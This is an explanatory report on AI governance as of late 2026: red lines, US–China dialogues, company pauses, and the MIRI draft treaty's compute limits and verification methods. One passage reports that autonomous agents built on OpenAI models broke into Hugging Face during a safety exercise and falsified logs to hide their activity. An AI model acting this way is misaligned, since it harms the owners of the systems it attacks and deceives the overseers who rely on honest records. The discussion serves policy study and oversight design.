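# Can international limits on dangerous AI change the long-run course of intelligence while biotechnology, neurotechnology and economic competition advance?

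## What could an agreement on AI change, and what could it leave unchanged?

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are agreements, among states or between states and companies, that restrict what AI systems may do, how capable they may become or how quickly developers may improve them. Calls for such limits became common in 2023. Zeng, Guan and colleagues mention several in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, asking for a pause in giant AI experiments; a statement by hundreds of experts and public figures ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war; and proposals for an agency to oversee superintelligence much as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material. Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose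 AI systems at a given time. The larger worry behind them is superintelligence, a system that would greatly outperform the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

A red line is a specific AI behaviour, use or capability that the parties agree must never occur or be built. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met in Beijing and proposed five red lines, under which AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, assist in developing weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. Zeng and colleagues see red lines as a fail-safe outside the machine that should hold even when the values engineers tried to build into it fail. They also find the Beijing list somewhat ad hoc, since no theory explains why it has only these five items.

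A limit on pace lets development continue, but more slowly, for instance by capping how much larger each year's models may be than the last year's. A ban forbids developing a whole class of system, however slowly. The categories sometimes overlap (a red line against ever building superintelligence is a ban), but most red lines would let a developer make systems as capable as it liked, provided the systems did not do the forbidden things.

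Limits on the pace and capability of AI need a measurable quantity, usually compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Inspectors can count it in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). But algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), treats hardware and software as substitutes, so that plentiful hardware can make up for poor algorithms, and good algorithms for scarce hardware. If, for illustration, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a developer under a fixed cap could after three years do what originally required eight times the cap.

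### The objection

Even if an agreement slowed or stopped frontier AI, humanity might still end up in a world run by greater-than-human intelligence, because AI is only one of the ways to get there. The mathematician Vinge (1993) made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four means by which science might produce superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks of computers and their users, intimate links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Having so many routes made him more confident that one would succeed. He also argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else" will have it first.

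Bostrom's book sets out the routes more carefully, and four of them matter most for an agreement on AI.

- Machine intelligence is a mind that programmers build in software, whether or not its design resembles a brain. An AI able to improve its own design might pass from modest to superhuman ability quickly, an event that *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another instalment in the series, defines as an intelligence explosion.
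- Biological enhancement raises the intelligence of human beings themselves, through means as ordinary as better nutrition or as ambitious as many rounds of genetic selection among embryos. The genetic methods, according to *SRG 4*, the group's summary of the rest of the chapter, might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.
- A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Bostrom thought it unlikely to yield superintelligence, partly because surgery is risky and partly because the eyes already deliver information faster than the rest of the brain can make use of it.
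- Brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom describes slicing a preserved brain, imaging the slices under microscopes and running the reconstructed network on a large computer, which he expects to require very sophisticated technology but no new deep theory.

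Bostrom's fifth route is networks and organisations, in which better communication and institutions make people collectively smarter. This is already happening, and nobody proposes to prohibit it.

According to *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a diagrammed guide to the book, machine intelligence and brain emulation can reach full superintelligence, while biological enhancement may reach only a weak form of it. Because the objection covers all of these routes, "the transition" here means the change from a world where unenhanced humans do the most capable thinking to one where other or enhanced minds do it. Its trajectory includes when it happens, by which technology, under whose control and with what result.

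The objection is hard to dismiss because there are several routes to a transition. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of their chances of failing. Suppose, using invented figures, that machine intelligence has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in the next hundred years and each of the other three routes has a 30 per cent chance. The chance of a transition is then about 97 per cent. A perfectly kept ban on the machine route would lower it to about 66 per cent, which is a real reduction but leaves a transition more likely than not. If the ban also pushed money and talent into the other three routes, raising each to 50 per cent, the total would climb back to about 88 per cent.

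This calculation is weakest in its assumption that the paths are independent. A participant in the discussion under *SRG 4* objected that there are not really many paths and that they depend on one another, and the literature partly supports this. Vinge noted that three of his four means depend largely on improvements in computer hardware. Emulation also needs enough hardware to run the model, so a limit on advanced chips would probably slow it along with AI. For BCIs, Bostrom argued in a passage that readers quote at length under *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* that faster input would do little unless the machinery that makes sense of it also improved. That machinery is most of the brain, and an artificial replacement for it would be human-level AI. A ban on such AI would therefore also block the most powerful version of the BCI route.

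These links do not apply to biological enhancement, which does not ultimately need a superhuman computer. But enhancement is linked to AI in another way, which supports the objection. Bostrom expected enhanced people to make faster progress in computer science and so bring machine intelligence closer. A ban on AI that left enhancement alone might therefore help produce the people best able to break it.

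### Four possible effects

An agreement could delay the transition, reorder it, reshape it or prevent it. Much of the disagreement about whether limits on AI are worthwhile comes from people having different effects in mind.

Suppose states halt the training of larger models for ten years and then let the treaty lapse. If the same companies resume the same race with the same methods, a transition that would have come in 2035 comes in 2045. The agreement has succeeded as a delay, but whether it has achieved anything more depends on what people did during those ten years.

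Reordering changes which technology arrives first, and doing this deliberately is called differential technology development. A treaty might restrict AI for two generations while genetic selection stays legal, so that enhanced people eventually build superintelligent machines. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom called this kind of sequence perhaps the most attractive path, because more competent people would oversee the arrival of machine intelligence. He favoured it even though he thought enhancement might bring that arrival somewhat earlier. Reordering can therefore succeed even if it does not delay AI. But if brain emulation came before AI, *Superintelligence 27* points out, a second transition, from emulations to AI, might follow. The second would probably be less abrupt, because fast and numerous emulations would already be at work, but humanity would have two dangerous transitions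 to survive, and the summary leaves it unclear whether the total risk would fall.

An agreement can also change the terms and safeguards of the transition to superintelligence while hardly delaying it. Suppose that governments required outside inspection and shared control of the first superintelligent system, and that compliance took three months. Despite the short delay, the agreement might determine whether one company, one state or many states controlled the system. Vinge doubted that safeguards could survive competition. He argued that rules strict enough to make a system safe would also make it less able, and that rivals would prefer the more dangerous versions. This is a good argument against relying on a company to restrain itself alone. It has less force against an agreement that binds every serious competitor to the same rules, although one capable competitor that cheated would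 bring the problem back.

Prevention is by far the hardest of the four. If everyone obeyed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, but genetically enhanced people outthought everyone else a century later, the ban would have failed to prevent the transition. It might still have delayed the transition by many decades and made human beings the winners. The absence of a transition would not be a success in itself. The only reasons Bostrom gave why machine superintelligence might never arrive were that another dangerous technology or some other catastrophe might destroy humanity first.

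The existence of other routes is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an agreement could achieve prevention, but a much weaker reason to doubt its other possible effects. To show that an agreement would make no difference, a critic would have to argue that the outcome is the same whichever technology comes first and whoever controls it. Neither Bostrom nor Vinge believed this. *SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that the route might matter a lot even if the capabilities at the end are similar. Vinge held that the transition will happen if it can, which is a contestable claim about technology in general, but he still thought people were free to set the initial conditions. He compared the situation to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and admitted that perhaps nobody knows which nudge is the right one.

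### Compared with what?

Each of the four effects is the difference between what happens with the agreement and what would have happened without it. Only one of these can be observed, so a treaty's record of compliance is weak evidence of its effect. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. If governments had banned superhuman machines that year, the ban would have remained unbroken well into the 2020s, but it would have deserved almost no credit, because nobody could have built the machines anyway. Conversely, a treaty that collapses after eight years looks like a failure, even though the transition might have come in the second year without it.

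The comparison thus depends on how fast AI would advance without restraint, and most measurements in 2026 suggest that it would advance very fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. On 20 November its researchers published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. Earlier in November METR published a review of the AI company Anthropic, based on internal data. It estimated that by October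 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed some 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research, but this estimate is also very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before the review was published.

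These figures describe work that a computer can check, and progress elsewhere looks slower. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. He also argues that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so his data and METR's partly describe different companies. Rapid progress on checkable tasks seems well established, but it is still unclear how much of it carries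 over to choosing research directions, which matters more for the date of a transition.

In the Anthropic review, the company's staff told METR that AI contributes to research there mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The Beijing scientists' red line, which bars AI from improving itself without human approval, would still allow nearly all of that assisted work. It would therefore do little to delay development now, but it might considerably reshape development later, when the autonomous share is larger. A limit on the pace of development would also cover the assisted work.

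The value of an agreement depends on how fast AI would have advanced without it, which is uncertain. Suppose a treaty freezes frontier AI from 2027 to 2037, and work then resumes from where it stopped. If the transition would otherwise have come in 2030, it now comes around 2040, and everyone alive in the 2030s lives under different conditions because of the treaty. If AI would otherwise have brought the transition in 2060, the freeze may delay that to 2070, but by then genetic enhancement or emulation will have had four decades to get there first. In that case, the pause may affect which technology brings about the transition more than when it happens.

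## What limits on dangerous AI have been agreed so far?

As of December 2026, no agreement between governments limits how capable frontier AI may become or how fast developers may improve it. The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Two leading companies have paused parts of their work. Scientists and campaigners have asked for much more.

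### The red lines as written

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), sets out five red lines. Three limit what AI systems are able to do. They cover systems that can copy or improve themselves, systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about the other lines. The line on power-seeking limits a system's actions, and the line on weapons covers systems that would substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

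A rule about what an AI system does leaves its developer free to make it more capable, but a rule about what it is able to do would require the developer to remove the ability or stop developing the system, even if it had never harmed anyone. Some of the Beijing red lines restrict abilities, so they would slow development if anyone enforced them.

The scientists also sketched how enforcement might work. Governments would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so they would know about the most advanced AI within their borders and could stop dangerous models from spreading. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, an international audit would check each country's rules, and companies would get access to global markets only if their country passed. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, for instance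 by rigorous testing or mathematical proof. Zeng and colleagues' complaint that the list is ad hoc is partly fair, but the scientists called it non-exhaustive and said they would add to it. The larger problem is that scientists cannot commit their governments to any of this.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates how hard the Beijing lines would be to apply. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The agents plainly carried out a cyberattack, but they crossed the line on cyberattacks only if the harm was "serious". They crossed the line on deception only if a system that falsifies logs in one episode can mislead people "consistently". A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that they crossed neither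 line, and no international body had the authority to decide.

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The signatories wanted the agreement to build on existing global frameworks and companies' existing promises, and to hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. With only weeks left, no such agreement exists, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

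### Should the lines be fixed?

Some people who take the dangers seriously also resist red lines. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing research institute, argues that no single threshold can permanently divide safe systems from unsafe ones. He prefers a graded approach.

A cap on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and a threshold based on a test of ability has a similar weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty forbids any model that succeeds in more than 20 per cent of simulated break-ins. A developer releases one that succeeds in 15 per cent. Six months later, its users have built better tools around the same model, and it succeeds in 40 per cent. The model now exceeds the limit, although nobody has retrained it. If the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies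 do, it cannot recall the model.

Under a graded scheme, a developer's duties would rise with the danger its system poses. A modest system might need only registration, a stronger one outside testing before release, and a stronger one still a government licence and a secure site. If a regulator set one threshold slightly too high, the mistake would be small, because a system that fell just below it would still face the duties of the lower grade. China's domestic regime is closer to this than to a short list of prohibitions. It relies on obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

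The case for fixed lines is strongest between rivals who do not trust each other. A government that suspects cheating must be able to point to something the other side has done that the agreement forbids. Under a system of grades, each party can argue that its newest system belongs one grade lower, and a party that wins several such arguments may end up far from what was first agreed. A fixed line comes closer to the fail-safe that Zeng and colleagues wanted.

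Grading also leaves open what the highest grade requires. If it is "do not build", the scheme still contains a red line. If it is a very demanding licence, developers may build anything, including superintelligence, once they have met the conditions, so the scheme might reshape the transition but could not prevent it.

The two approaches can be combined. An agreement could define the forbidden outcome in words, such as an AI that improves itself without human approval, and let a technical body revise the tests and compute thresholds every year. The Beijing statement already has roughly this form, since it lists outcomes and leaves the methods of measurement for later work. The difficulty is political, because revising the tests changes what is forbidden in practice. The United States and China would each want a veto over changes, and the thresholds might then become outdated, as Liu warns.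 Even so, this approach seems better than a single number fixed for decades, or a grading system that forbids nothing even at the highest grade.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States agreed during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said that the dialogue would be part of the existing economic and trade talks, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the two had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leadership and a regular occasion to meet, but it may also make the dialogue depend on trade relations. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according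 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The United States and China formally announced a dialogue on AI at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House said on 25 September that the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. The next day China's State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose. Both governments also announced a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements, which match closely apart from the dialogue's name and contain no limits.

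The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The difference matters less than it looks, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general and doesn't commit anyone to a position on systems that far outperform the best humans.

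The incident channel has the more definite purpose of the two arrangements. If an AI system in one country escaped and attacked a power grid in the other, the victim might take it for a deliberate strike, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could operate, each government would need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing a report on. He also expected the channel to need its own technical staff.

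The experts VOA interviewed disagreed about where that threshold would be. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it crossed a border, but it might well fail Chan's. If the threshold were high, neither country would use the channel to report the near misses from which the other could learn most.

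Bessent had larger plans for the November round. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

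When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, told reporters in Washington the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would require, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply to the two countries. At the same briefing, Trump promised to keep pushing for more data centres in the United States and to penalise companies that built them abroad, which is hard to reconcile with any plan to slow AI down.

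The most specific agreement is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Bessent said the presidents had agreed to this, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is the closest thing to a red line that the two governments have accepted together, but it limits only how militaries use AI, not how capable the AI can be. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, and that they have not settled which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute could therefore count as involved. The Global Times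 account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention military decisions.

The firm restrictions between the United States and China are American export rules, which legally limit the chips that China may buy. Bessent put the ceiling at Nvidia's second-tier H200. The rules may well slow Chinese developers, but they are not a mutual limit, and Bessent defends them as part of keeping an American lead. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chip industry, which could in time make the rules less effective.

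Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. A safety framework issued in 2024 under China's internet regulator said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, cited in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the article for the journal's own view, but it does not call for slowing down, so recognizing that AI might escape control is evidently not enough to produce an agreement to build less of it.

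Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The November results went slightly further, but only in statements whose terms nobody has published.

### What the companies have done

Some companies have gone further than governments in one respect, by stopping work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced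 a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards.

A short pause delays AI progress only slightly. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, a complete two-week standstill would forgo about an eighth of a doubling, or about 9 per cent in task length. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training, so it probably had a smaller effect. Anthropic's pause did not prevent the speed-up that METR estimated at the company by October. OpenAI's September pause could matter more because it had no fixed end, but the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. A company can also withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its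 commitment to halt development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going beyond such unilateral steps. He called for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators with real access could detect a dangerous system early, but they could not by themselves make a company stop. Industry coordination and global cooperation, which would slow the whole field, are still proposals.

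The reception in China was hostile. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, described the calls from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. CNA reports that Global Times called the slowdown a Cold War playbook. Such criticism is predictable from state media, but it raises a serious problem. If three American companies set the pace among themselves, Chinese developers would have no say in the terms and little reason to follow them. *China Daily* also wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", which is true and could be used to argue for a treaty.

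On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding. It might still improve safety, since a bad audit would embarrass a company and alarm its investors. But a company could pass every audit and keep building larger models as fast as before.

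AI diplomacy at the United Nations has so far consisted mostly of speeches. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September, and a Chinese diplomat there urged governments that month to approach military AI cautiously. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also welcomed the AI talks with the United States, through which the two governments with the most advanced AI industries currently deal with each other directly.

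### Which measures bind, and which slow anything?

The table includes the American chip rules for comparison, although they are not an agreement.

| Measure | Does it bind? | Does anyone check it? | Does it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines (March 2024) | No; scientists proposed them | No | No, though some lines would if enforced |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | No; it is an appeal to governments | No | No |
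| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Only as a political promise to meet | No formal check, though absence would be obvious | No |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | Only as a political promise; triggers undisclosed | No known method | No |
| Humans in major military decisions (November 2026) | Only as an understanding that the US side has described | No known method | No; it limits use |
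| US–China "joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Not yet; no published terms | No | Not so far |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic (August and September 2026) | No; each company can end its own | Mainly the companies themselves | Yes, for part of their work and probably not by much |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (September 2026) | No; voluntary pledges | The evaluators would be the check | Only if a company stops because of what they find |
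| White House accord (September 2026) | No; voluntary | External auditors, under the companies' promise | Not directly |
| UN discussions (2026) | No | No | No |
| US chip restrictions (latest in November 2026) | Yes, under US law | US authorities, through export licences | Possibly in China; they do not limit US developers |

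## How would a strong international agreement slow AI development?

Researchers outside government have drafted detailed designs for binding limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop general-purpose AI from advancing, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a rival design called Plan A, in which AI would keep advancing under joint American and Chinese supervision and reach superintelligence in 2040. The two designs differ on whether to restrict new research or publish it, but both begin by counting the world's AI chips.

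### Why count chips?

Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing power is well suited to regulation. Inspectors can detect it because large clusters fill whole data centres, and they can measure it, for instance in operations per second. Governments can also restrict access to it because chips are physical objects.

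Few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain but still think states could monitor production.

Ideas are much harder to control than chips. A better training method may fit in a few pages of mathematics, which a researcher can memorise and teach to a hundred people. No inspector can count how many people know it. Since better algorithms can reduce the number of chips developers need, a treaty that limits only chips becomes less effective every year.

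### The MIRI draft: a halt

The draft sets its limits by the total number of operations that go into training a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may run it without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must report it first, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

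Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute as a proxy. They set the upper threshold slightly below the scale of near-frontier models in August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By then, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the threshold. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them much further.

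The limit on training works only if governments know where the chips are. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. This cutoff follows from the training thresholds, because under optimistic assumptions 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small unregistered cluster could therefore train models that need no permission, but training a forbidden one would be very slow.

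Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. They would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors had overseen their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the treaty's governing council could cap total production.

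Smaller clusters of chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 is well below the size they are confident anyone could detect from outside a country. To find small clusters, the treaty would rely on sales records, police work and whistleblowers, with foreign inspectors overseeing the search.

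The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken its limits on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, then after a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP did at the start. Sixteen chips could complete the smaller run in a week. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Nobody knows how to monitor those, and the drafters think nobody should want to. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold on its own.

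The treaty would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, according to Scher and colleagues, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These checks are the least certain part of the design because inspectors can't know what a scientist left out of an interview, whereas they can find missing chips by counting.

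The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its head could change them immediately for thirty days, but a lasting change would need both governments to agree. Being able to change them quickly is useful because, at the cited rate of progress, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 already achieves about what DeepSeek-V3's larger run did.

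Treaty members would not supply AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside the treaty. If a state pursued superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues think this enforcement has to be global. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American–Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

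The drafters acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. The drafters consider this risk less dangerous than letting one company build superintelligence, which might put between one and ten people in control of it. That comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is without a treaty. If it is many decades away, the treaty would bring surveillance immediately but avert the concentration of power only much later.

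The drafters also say that the political will for the full treaty does not yet exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to it. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be an early step of this kind if the two governments agree on what to report, which they have not yet done.

The draft aims to delay the transition. Its first article forbids superintelligence "by any means", but the restrictions would end once the danger had passed. Possible conditions for lifting them include a science of AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over many years, and a single, globally monitored development project. If nobody ever met the conditions, the delay would become permanent for AI. The draft's definition of AI, "a computational system", would probably also cover a brain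 emulation, but not a genetically enhanced person.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An operator can register all its chips and still use them for forbidden training, so inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or only running a finished one. The MIRI draft lets inspectors use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the operator's declared work to see whether it matches. If these methods don't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off.

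Repeating the work could expose a company's secrets to a rival government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit this risk. Devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world would compute hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying data. Nobody could learn anything useful from the codes alone, but they would commit the operator to a particular record. An auditor could later pick some of the codes and demand the matching data, which would go to a secure facility for checking instead of to the rival government.

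*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes how such a facility might operate. Several different kinds of computer would repeat the same work, so neither country would have to trust a single design that the other might have tampered with. Physical isolation and memory wiping would help prevent leaks.

These methods check only declared chips. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to find undeclared chips and to decide which work the rules should allow. The equipment is also at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building on one rack of Nvidia chips. A treaty would need equipment that works across data centres with 100,000 chips or more, even if states try to defeat it.

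Estimates of how long this would take depend on what people want to build. Monitoring equipment for data centres could be ready in one to two years, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text. Scher and colleagues expect good security mechanisms inside the chips to take another two to five years, and would rely until then on inspectors with continuous physical access. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the initial equipment at less than $10 billion and the added cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent.

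Some limits would be much harder to check than a cap on training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that states have workable ways to verify many AI agreements, but that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political difficulties. The US–China understanding on military AI is partly about such devices. A limit on large data centres would require more of both countries but be easier to check.

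### Plan A: a supervised ascent

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tells a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments act just before an intelligence explosion that would otherwise produce superintelligence in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the story reflects the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

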